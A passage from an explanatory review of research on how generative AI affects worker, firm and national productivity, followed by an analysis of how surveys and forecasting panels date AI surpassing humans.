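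The weakest workers at Alibaba gained the most, but the top fifth got worse. Their ratings fell and more of their customers came back. Ni and colleagues point out that when these workers used the assistant, they spent longer away in other chats and were slower to return. They don't think the workers trusted the assistant too much, since this group used it less than others did and was more sceptical of it. The gap between workers therefore narrowed partly because the best ones did worse.

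In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, the economist Alex Imas describes a trial with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Access to an AI assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated participants on a business task. Most of the gap returned when participants did a follow-up exercise without AI.

Other studies found that AI helped stronger performers more. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an assistant based on GPT-4 and followed 640 owners for five months. Imas reports that average revenue and profit did not change detectably, but businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, and those that had been doing badly fell by 8 to 10%. Merola and colleagues cite a study of debate preparation in which the benefits went mainly to the best performers. They also cite a telemarketing study in which AI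 found the leads and people did the persuading, which helped the stronger salespeople but could leave the weaker ones with more of the difficult customers.

*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI study materials, offers a good explanation for the difference. It points out that AI narrowed gaps where it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or where its output was reliably good. In the Kenyan trial, the assistant gave open-ended advice and the owners had to decide which of it to follow, which may be the very skill that weaker owners lack. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, found something similar when they randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill at getting useful answers out of the model and checking them predicted who gained, but school grades and prior knowledge did not. People without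 this skill gained little or even did worse.

AI tools speed up short tasks that the AI does well, but the gains are unreliable elsewhere. The published evidence probably makes the speedup look more general than it is. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), the longer review behind the ILO's brief, reports that over 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, and that results on complex tasks were mixed.

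### Office assistants in ordinary use

Companies now build AI assistants into the software their staff already use. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, can draft documents and emails. In a study of many firms by Dillon and colleagues, summarised by Merola and colleagues, workers with Copilot spent less time on email and routine drafting, but their time in meetings did not change. In an experiment with 776 Procter & Gamble employees, AI improved the product ideas of both individuals and teams. Imas reports that it also made the proposals of technical and commercial staff more alike, because each group could use the model for what it didn't know.

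The savings look much smaller as a share of the working week. Merola and colleagues cite a survey of 5,512 Korean workers. About half used generative AI for their jobs, and these users saved an average of 3.8% of their active working time. American users reported saving 5.4% of their weekly hours and Danish users about 3%. A 5.4% saving is an uplift of under 1.06x, far below the 3x that METR's technical workers reported.

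These surveys are compatible with the early experiments. If a manager spends a tenth of the week on the kind of writing that Noy and Zhang tested, doing it in 40% less time saves 4% of the week. In Korea, a single task accounted for about 70% of the typical user's saving. But the survey figures are all self-reported, and much of the data predates agents that can work across a company's files and software. Those agents might save time on a larger share of the week's work.

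### Do the gains grow as models improve?

Most trials compare one model with no model, so they can't show whether a better model would have helped more. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, tested this by randomly assigning people different models.

In the first experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators did short translations with one of 13 models or without AI. Access to a model cut the average time from ten minutes to about seven. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them, which is a rough guide to a model's ability. Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by a further 12.3% and raised grades. Translators who had been slower than the median without AI saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster half.

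The second experiment covered a wider range of office work. In the later *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers a task from their own profession, such as revising a financial report or assessing a contract, which took about 26 minutes on average. Participants using one of the 13 AI models earned 81% more base pay per minute because they finished faster, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7.

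Each year of progress in the models cut the time by a further 8%. At that rate, it would take more than eight years for better models to halve the time again. The 8% estimate is only just distinguishable from zero, and the separate effect of training compute, about 6% for each tenfold increase, is not distinguishable from zero. Merali found no clear gain from AI on tasks that required several steps in other software, such as making a project timetable in a spreadsheet and emailing it. This finding is probably out of date, because participants had only a text chatbot and current agents can carry out many of those steps themselves.

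On tasks that needed no other software, people working without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7 for quality. The weaker models scored about the same on their own, and the best models scored above 6. People using AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so they improved the weaker models' drafts but made the best models' drafts worse.

Merali suggests that participants stopped once the work seemed good enough, or lowered it toward their own standard. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with the pay, because a grade of 5 or more doubled the fee from $15 to $30. Someone with one of the best models would usually have earned more by pasting in the kind of answer it produced alone. Perhaps participants could not recognise the better answer, or wrote poorer prompts than the researcher did. Whatever the reason, a trial that graded only the assisted work would have found no improvement across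 these models, even though the models' work alone had gone from roughly matching an unaided person's to far surpassing it. A flat productivity gain is therefore weak evidence that AI has stopped improving.

Research on programming also gives little sign that gains are growing. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled studies of programmers published from 2022 to 2025, adding them in order of date. The combined effect settled at a third of a standard deviation, a modest gain, and did not rise as models improved. But the combined effect changes slowly because it includes all the earlier studies, and later researchers may have chosen harder tasks. Merali's design is better for testing whether gains grow as models improve, because participants with different models did the same work.

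### What short experiments leave out

Nearly all the tasks in these experiments took less than two hours, while an office project can last for months. During a project, a mistake in an early document can spread into later ones, and the person in charge has to remember why the team made each decision. A productivity gain on one report may not carry over to a project like that.

The researchers also decided what participants should do. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that real assignments are often vague, and that employees have to work out what is needed before they can ask for it. The Kenyan trial is the main exception. The owners chose which problems to raise and which advice to follow, and they saw no gain on average.

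Experiments that pay participants based on an immediate grade also leave out accountability, so they will tend to overstate how much time AI saves professionals who must answer for their work. A lawyer or accountant who signs a document may have to check all of it, however good the AI's drafts usually are, while a participant who writes an anonymous press release does not have to defend it to a client later.

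The effects on learning could take years to appear, and the early evidence is mixed. The support workers kept some of their gains when the assistant was unavailable. But Imas reports that when Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, the half with AI scored 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group saved only about two minutes, a difference that could have been due to chance. Those who asked the AI for explanations did better than those who let it do the work.

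Even the best workers at the software company followed the assistant's suggestions more closely over time, although this made their chats slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the assistant had learned from these workers, so if they contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions may be less able to handle new problems.

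## Why do firms and economies gain less than individual tasks do?

A developer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend meetings, wait for reviews and find out what customers want. These activities limit how much a faster tool can speed up the whole job, and a short formula gives the limit.

### The task-share formula

Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and an AI tool makes a share *s* of it *k* times as fast. That share now takes *s*/*k*, while the rest still takes 1 − *s*. The uplift for the whole job is therefore:

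uplift = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run if only part of it can be split between processors.

If a developer spends 30% of a 40-hour week, or 12 hours, writing code, doubling coding speed cuts the time for the same work to 34 hours, a productivity gain of about 18%. Coding ten times as fast cuts it to 29.2 hours, a gain of 37%. Even instant coding would leave the other 28 hours of work, limiting the gain to 43%. Each further doubling also adds less than the one before. The second adds about 10%, because after the first, coding takes only 6 of the 34 hours.

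The gain is smaller still if the tool slows other parts of the job. Suppose this developer spends four hours a week reviewing colleagues' code, and code written with AI takes twice as long to review. The week's work then takes 38 hours instead of 34, and the gain from doubling coding speed falls from 18% to 5%.

The formula assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, with every finished feature needing as much coding, reviewing and discussion as before. But people do more of a task when it takes less time. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a study by Hoffmann and colleagues in which developers who got GitHub Copilot spent more of their time on code and less on project management. If the developer above now codes for 20 hours a week at double speed and spends the other 20 on everything else, they do what used to be 60 hours of work in a 40-hour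 week. That is a 50% uplift, above the formula's supposed ceiling of 43%.

The developer's employer is 50% better off only if the extra code is as useful as the project management it replaced. If the code is more like the dashboard in METR's example, the employer gains much less.

### What firms report

Employers' own estimates of the gain are small. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, in late 2025 and early 2026. They asked how much AI had changed each company's output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. Subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue gives a second estimate of the productivity gain.

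On average, the executives reported that AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their answers about revenue and staff implied a gain of only 0.6%. The median executive reported no gain. For 2026, the executives expected an average gain of 3.0% when asked directly, while their answers about revenue and staff implied 1.8%.

Baslandze and colleagues suggest that better work takes time to raise revenue. They note that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the gain implied by their 2026 revenue forecasts, which fits a one-year delay. But the executives may also have been too optimistic, as the developers in METR's trial were. The executives also supplied both sets of figures and decided for themselves how much of their revenue growth to credit to AI, so the comparison isn't quite one between perception and measurement.

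Revenue can also be a misleading measure of gains across firms. If AI helps one shop win customers from another, the first shop's revenue per worker rises, but the two shops together may sell no more. If competition instead makes both shops cut their prices, customers benefit, but revenue may not rise.

Other surveys have found similar results. Imas summarises one by Yotzov and colleagues of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but over 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment in the previous three years. The executives expected a 1.4% productivity gain over the next three years.

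Aldasoro and colleagues studied more than 12,000 firms and found a more favourable result. Adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% in the European Union, though Rinehart notes that the smallest firms had no detectable gain. To limit selection effects, the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. This method works only if the industries where American firms adopted AI early weren't already improving faster in Europe for other reasons.

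Average gains are small partly because many firms barely use AI. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, cite a Census Bureau survey in which only about 17% of American firms used any kind of AI in March 2026. In a McKinsey survey, the figure was 88%, but large corporations made up much of the sample. Half of American workers had used AI at work by late 2025, according to Gallup, and 13% used it every day.

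### Pay and jobs

If AI made workers much more productive, one might expect their pay, their hours or the number of people employed to change. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such changes in Denmark by linking surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations to official records. An early version of the study, which Rinehart cites, found average time savings of 2.8%. Imas reports that the March 2026 version found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and ruled out effects larger than 2%.

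The time savings may still have been real. If a quarter of a 2.8% time saving reached workers as higher pay, their earnings would rise by 0.7%, which is too little for the study to detect. Some workers probably took the saved time as a break, and about 8% of chatbot users said they had taken on entirely new tasks. The study makes it unlikely that chatbots had transformed these jobs by the end of 2024, but it provides little evidence about the agents that came later.

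The American evidence on employment is more disputed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to follow workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Rinehart reports that employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6% among 22- to 25-year-olds between late 2022 and July 2025, but rose by 6 to 9% among older workers. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

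But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. Rinehart quotes the economist Jed Kolko, who points out that they may also be the ones where companies overhired during the pandemic, or where remote work is easier. Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that in their data the link between exposure and falling employment becomes statistically significant only in 2024. Imas finds that timing more plausible, since the models of 2022 weren't good enough to replace many people.

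Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and says claims of harm to particular groups are premature. Any effect on the workforce as a whole still looks small. The executives in Baslandze and colleagues' survey expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, with cuts at large companies and slight growth at small ones. But they expected routine clerical work's share of jobs to fall by more than two percentage points over three years.

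Employment is a poor measure of productivity. A firm whose staff become 20% more productive might lay people off, or cut prices, sell more and hire. A firm that stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve will have fewer employees before it becomes any more productive.

### The productivity J-curve

When a firm adopts a technology that changes how it works, its measured productivity can fall before it rises. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm with 100 employees who each produce one unit a day might take ten of them off production to redesign its processes around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so output per worker drops by 10%. The new procedures and training that the ten develop are valuable, but the statistics mostly don't count them as output. Once the ten return to production and the new process makes everyone 20% more productive,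 the firm produces 120 units. Its measured productivity has risen by a third from the low point, although the true improvement is 20%.

Factories changed slowly in this way when they switched from steam to electricity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing it with one large electric motor saved little, because the machines still had to stand where the belts could reach them. The larger gains came when manufacturers gave machines their own motors and rearranged the building to suit the work. Rinehart, drawing on the economic historian Paul David, dates the start of the transition to the 1890s. Electricity did not overtake steam in American manufacturing until around 1920, and the changeover took until the 1940s.

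Computers also took a long time to affect measured productivity. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that much of the American productivity revival in the 1990s came from retailers, which had used computers to reorganise deliveries and stock. AI might spread faster than either technology, since a company can subscribe to a chatbot without rebuilding anything, but the company may still have to change who does which tasks and who checks the work.

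The J-curve explanation is hard to test at first, because firms would also spend money on a useless technology without raising output. If the explanation is right, the firms that reorganised early should pull ahead later. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, thinks a few already have. He divided firms into three groups in an interview with 冯 (2026) for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Some have hired people to work out how to use AI and are less productive for now. Most have not used it on a large scale. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and gained a lot.

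### Acemoglu's forecast

Economists can also use the task-share formula to forecast the productivity gain for a whole economy. The time saved, *s* − *s*/*k*, is the share of work affected multiplied by the proportion of time saved on it. When that share is small, the productivity gain is close to this product. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied this reasoning to costs instead of time in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024).

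Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.66% over ten years. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for just under a quarter of those within the decade, or 4.6% of the economy's work. Early experiments on writing and customer support suggested savings of about 27% in labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs once equipment and other inputs are included. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives the 0.66% gain. Total factor productivity measures output relative to labour and capital together, so it doesn't rise just because workers have more equipment.

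Critics dispute all of these inputs. The share of tasks that firms would find profitable came from a study of image-recognition systems, which often need expensive customisation, while a language model can do many jobs for the price of a subscription. The estimate of cost savings came from people using the tools of 2020 to 2023. Baslandze and colleagues note that Aghion and Bunel used a similar framework with other inputs and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points *a year*, which ranges from Acemoglu's figure to almost twenty times as much.

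A further objection is that the calculation covers only cheaper ways of doing existing work and leaves out new products and faster research. Baily and colleagues think that generative AI may be an "invention in the method of invention", like the microscope, and so could raise productivity growth for much longer than a tool that only cuts costs.

The figure of 0.66% now looks too low as an upper limit for the decade. Baslandze and colleagues' survey results imply a gain of about 0.5% in 2025 alone, using a revenue-based measure of total factor productivity, and current agents can do many tasks that the chatbots of 2023 could not. But this is a judgement about the inputs to the estimate, since official statistics have not settled the question.

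The Economist made a similar calculation for a single year. Generative AI was involved in 4.1% of American working hours in late 2024 and 5.7% by mid-2025, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. If AI makes those hours 15 to 30% more productive, this increase would add about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. The Economist considers this estimate too generous because it assumes that people use all the time they save productively.

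### The dispute over American productivity

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours barely changed. An annual rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so productivity rose by about 0.9% during the quarter itself. It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

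Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI's effect was finally visible in productivity figures. In Imas's summary of the argument, productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade. Official revisions had removed about 403,000 jobs from the payroll figures while output stayed strong, so fewer people had produced that output than first reported. Brynjolfsson thinks the economy is leaving the low part of the J-curve, led by a few firms that use agents to automate whole processes.

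In making this case, Brynjolfsson used a growth rate of 3.7% for the economy in the fourth quarter of 2025. Five days after the article appeared, official data put the rate at 1.4%, although a government shutdown explained some of the weakness. Furman, who had been sceptical, still agreed in March that AI may be contributing to productivity growth. By July, he estimated that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, a small part of the total rise of about 14%.

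The timing of the pickup in U.S. productivity growth makes it hard to attribute mainly to AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They find only small effects from AI so far, but expect large ones in future. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but this explains little of the national increase, most of which came from a small set of industries.

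Investment is a leading rival explanation. Workers usually produce more per hour when they have more equipment, even if their methods haven't improved. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* finds that labour productivity has risen since 2022 while total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, has not. AI is partly responsible for the investment, since companies are spending heavily on data centres, but building a data centre adds to output whether or not the models it runs later help anyone work better.

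Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* attributes 0.8 percentage points of 2025's 2.2% growth to total factor productivity and 0.9 to capital. Some of the difference from the San Francisco Fed's result may come from the adjustment for intensity of use. The J-curve is also a reason to expect measured total factor productivity to be too low while firms are reorganising, so weak figures are stronger evidence against a large gain now than against one later.

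Changes in the workforce can raise average productivity even when no individual becomes more productive. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100 of output an hour and 10 each produce $40, for an average of $94. If five of the less productive workers leave, the average rises to almost $97, a gain of 3%. The Economist suggests that tighter immigration policy has had this effect in the United States by removing workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low.

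Some of the recent growth may also be noise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), and revised the estimate to 2.1% three months later. For 2025, Brynjolfsson estimated growth of 2.7% and The Economist estimated 1.9%, though they used different data. Output has grown at least two percentage points faster than employment in nearly a third of years since 1950, so a year like 2025 is not unusual.

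Better data would help only partly. Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* that the American national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists have to infer its effect. A contribution of a few tenths of a percentage point a year would fit most of the evidence, but it would be hard to see in figures that often change by more than that when the government revises them.

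### What national figures reveal about the crossover

National productivity gains can be small even if AI is very capable. If people use AI for 5.7% of working hours, the national gain under the task-share formula is at most 6%, even if the AI does that work instantly and perfectly. If one company had a system that outperformed professionals in every office job, national output would hardly change until other firms had bought it and reorganised around it. AGI as the LEAP panel defines it could therefore arrive well before it appeared in productivity statistics.

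Strong productivity figures are no better than weak ones as a guide to when AI will surpass humans. Information technology raised productivity more in the late 1990s than executives report AI doing today, but the computers of that time were nowhere near matching people at most work. A modest tool used in every office could raise national output more than a much more capable one used in a few laboratories. A construction boom or a change in immigration can also raise measured productivity without any improvement in AI.

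Steady, moderate growth wouldn't show that the crossover is far away either. Suppose AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people. If it can do half of all work, the formula gives an uplift of only about 2x. At 90% the uplift is about 9x, and at 99% it is about 50x, because people still have to do the last 1%. Most of the potential gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, and the national figures could look fairly ordinary until AI can do nearly everything. The same arithmetic applies inside AI companies, where the tasks still left to people limit how much AI can speed up research.

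## What dates do surveys and forecasting panels give?

Productivity figures are a poor guide to when AI will surpass humans, so researchers have also asked survey respondents and forecasting panels. These groups give AI a 50% chance of surpassing humans by dates that range from 2033 to 2116. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from how the questions were worded and how the answers were combined.

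### How a survey turns answers into a date

The best-known dates come from the October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Its 2,778 respondents were researchers who had published the year before in one of six leading AI conferences or journals. Averaging the curves fitted to each respondent's three answers gave high-level machine intelligence (machines that beat people at every task) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

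The 2047 date combines answers to two versions of the survey question that gave very different results. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines the raw answers. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 20. When they were asked for the probability within 20 years, the median answer was only 30%, and it took 40 years to reach 50%. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version, so the two groups should have held similar views. After fitting and averaging, one version puts high-level machine intelligence 17 years away and the other puts it 34 years away. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same problem. Nobody knows which version better reflects what people think.

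The choice of curve matters less. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance on the fitted curve was 99.98%. Even so, when Adamczewski used curves that passed through every point, the combined result hardly changed.

The method of combining the curves matters much more. If three people put the chance of an event by 2050 at 5%, 10% and 90%, the mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Grace and colleagues use the mean, so a confident minority can raise the early part of the combined curve a lot. Averaging the years instead would not give a useful date. The survey team entered answers of "never" as 100 million years, so the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation of labour is 784,000 years.

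Adamczewski took the median and merged the questions about tasks and occupations. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and merging the questions accounts for some of the change. Still, analysts can report either 2047 or 2073 from the same survey without making a mistake.

### Why two similar questions give dates 69 years apart

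Respondents asked about occupations gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The gap between the two milestones has been more than sixty years in all three published surveys, so it isn't a fluke. Respondents were assigned to the two groups at random, so a difference in the groups' views is unlikely to explain it.

One difference is that respondents asked about occupations had to consider specific jobs before estimating when all jobs would be automated. They first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they expected to be among the last and estimated a date for that too. "Every task" includes the hardest tasks in the economy, but nothing prompted respondents asked about tasks to think of one. The task question also told people to assume that science would continue without major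 disruption, while the occupation question did not.

The earlier questions seem the more likely cause. If so, 2116 may be the more carefully considered answer to the survey's literal question, although most people quote 2047. The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours offers two other explanations in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Respondents may have imagined people keeping certain jobs, such as the priesthood, even once machines could do them better, or they may not have thought very hard. The first explanation would mean that they ignored the survey's instruction to set such cases aside.

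Grace and colleagues estimated a date in a third way, by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At the same rate, the remaining progress would take a median of 19 years. This is close to the 24 years from the task question and far below the 93 years for occupations. But each answer covers only one area, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the typical one.

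The later date, for full automation of labour, is also much less stable. Adamczewski found that estimates of the chance of full automation by years such as 2080 and 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%. The average estimate therefore rises slowly, taking about sixty years to go from 20% to 50%. If everyone's estimate rose by ten percentage points, the median date would move about twenty years earlier. For high-level machine intelligence, the average makes the same climb in 16 years, so an equal change of opinion would move the date by only about five years.

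Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT came out, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. In the previous six years, the first date had moved by only one year. New respondents don't explain the change, because those from the two conferences in the earlier survey gave almost the same answers as the rest. Forecasts for the next decade changed far less. The dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

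### Are AI researchers the right people to ask?

Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part. If AI enthusiasts were more likely to respond, the survey's dates would be too early. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, defends it in an *FAQ* and argues that this bias is probably small. It notes that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that respondents received $50 regardless of their views.

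The survey team compared respondents with non-respondents where it could and found some imbalances. The share of people working in industry was only 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. People in Asia were somewhat less likely than average to reply, and respondents who had been undergraduates there expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. A more representative sample might therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

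Only 7.6% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to when such AI would arrive. This eases the worry that enthusiasts skewed the results, but it also means that most of the dates came from people who had not studied the question. A researcher can publish good papers on one kind of algorithm without predicting the progress of the whole field. Neither years in the field nor citations had a significant effect on the forecasts.

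AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024 and said in October 2025 that it would publish the results soon. The dates published so far therefore come from people who had not yet seen a coding agent complete a task that takes a person a day.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly polls the same panel, called LEAP, to track how its members' forecasts change. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts who responded were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Most of them do not build AI. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate at predicting political and economic events, and about a thousand members of the public.

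The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about AGI. The experts thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, gave a median date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. The three-year difference is small compared with the 26 years between the median expert's 25% and 75% dates.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance that advanced AI would exist by 2060, 13 years later than their more recent forecast. The two forecasts define advanced AI differently, so the comparison is only a rough guide. On nearer-term questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. They expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts say 2030 and the public 2037.

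AGI counts as having arrived only once more than half of the panel agrees that it has. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2040, and expects colleagues to argue about it for five years, should therefore answer 2045. This is a sensible way to settle a question that has no agreed test, but the date may be somewhat later than when panelists expect a qualifying system to exist.

The institute's summary also gives two definitions. The main text requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote requires it to beat "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The panel presumably saw the first, which is far more detailed. A reader who relied on the footnote would think the experts had forecast a date for a harder milestone.

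Asking people to predict each other's opinions has already caused one misreading. An earlier wave described several scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would say each came closest to reality. Experts' average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid", would have given the same answer. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out.

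One of those critiques, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), also describes a much larger wording effect. In a 2023 survey by the institute, changing the question changed people's estimates of an existential risk by a factor of 750,000. AI Impacts explains that one group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave odds in the form "1 in X". Wording probably affects dates less than it affects tiny probabilities, but the AI Impacts surveys show that it can still shift dates by decades.

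Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that across all questions, about half of the variation in the panel's answers came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. So even if the experts all agreed, the forecasts would still be very uncertain.

### How quickly the answers age

When the survey's eighth wave opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected by December, and some of them may not yet have answered the survey.

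The panel's broader expectations have changed more slowly. In both 2025 and 2026, the institute asked the panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their first answer, despite a year of fast progress.

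### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. Its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four conditions for such a system. According to a copy of the rules on Longterm Wiki, one is passing a two-hour conversation in which judges try hard to expose it as a machine. Another is general robotic ability. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026, nearly 2,000 forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all four conditions by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

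| Who | When asked | What they were dating | 50% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
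| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | One system meets four conditions | 2033 |

The Metaculus date is 17 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date, even though the LEAP definition leaves out physical work. This may be partly because the Metaculus conditions are easier in other ways. 80,000 Hours points out that they don't include working independently for long periods or having new scientific ideas, so a system could meet them and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also choose which questions to answer, and those who choose this one are probably more excited about AI than most people.

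The median forecast on Metaculus has moved a long way in both directions, so a headline that cites it needs to give the forecast's date. In 2020 the median was about fifty years away. It later moved to April 2030, when the question had 1,499 forecasters, and then to July 2032, when it had 1,741.

### Individuals who keep changing their minds

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 13 people who have published precise forecasts more than once, alongside Metaculus and FutureSearch's own forecast. The 13 include Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. The forecast event is roughly that AI could do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, although FutureSearch acknowledges that this definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely.

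Most of the group moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated their forecast moved it earlier, which FutureSearch attributes to rapid progress at Anthropic.

A good forecaster should not be able to predict which way their next update will go. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, but expects next month's news to raise that to 50%, already has a reason to go above 40%. FutureSearch's writer admits to feeling able to predict the direction of the next update. This suggests that these forecasters may still be reacting too slowly, or that they may be overreacting to the most recent events, but the record is too short to tell which.

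When forecasts move together, the forecasters may have seen the same evidence or copied one another. Kokotajlo and Lifland work on forecasts together, and anyone on Metaculus can read what Amodei predicts. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to state whose views they are relying on, because otherwise a listener can't tell. If five people have each taken their date from Kokotajlo, hearing it from all five tells a listener little more than hearing it from him alone.

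### Does averaging help?

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that many of their respondents must be badly wrong, since they disagree so much. They argue that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are not. AI Impacts adds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that a large number of fairly well-informed guesses is often better than an official's own assumption.

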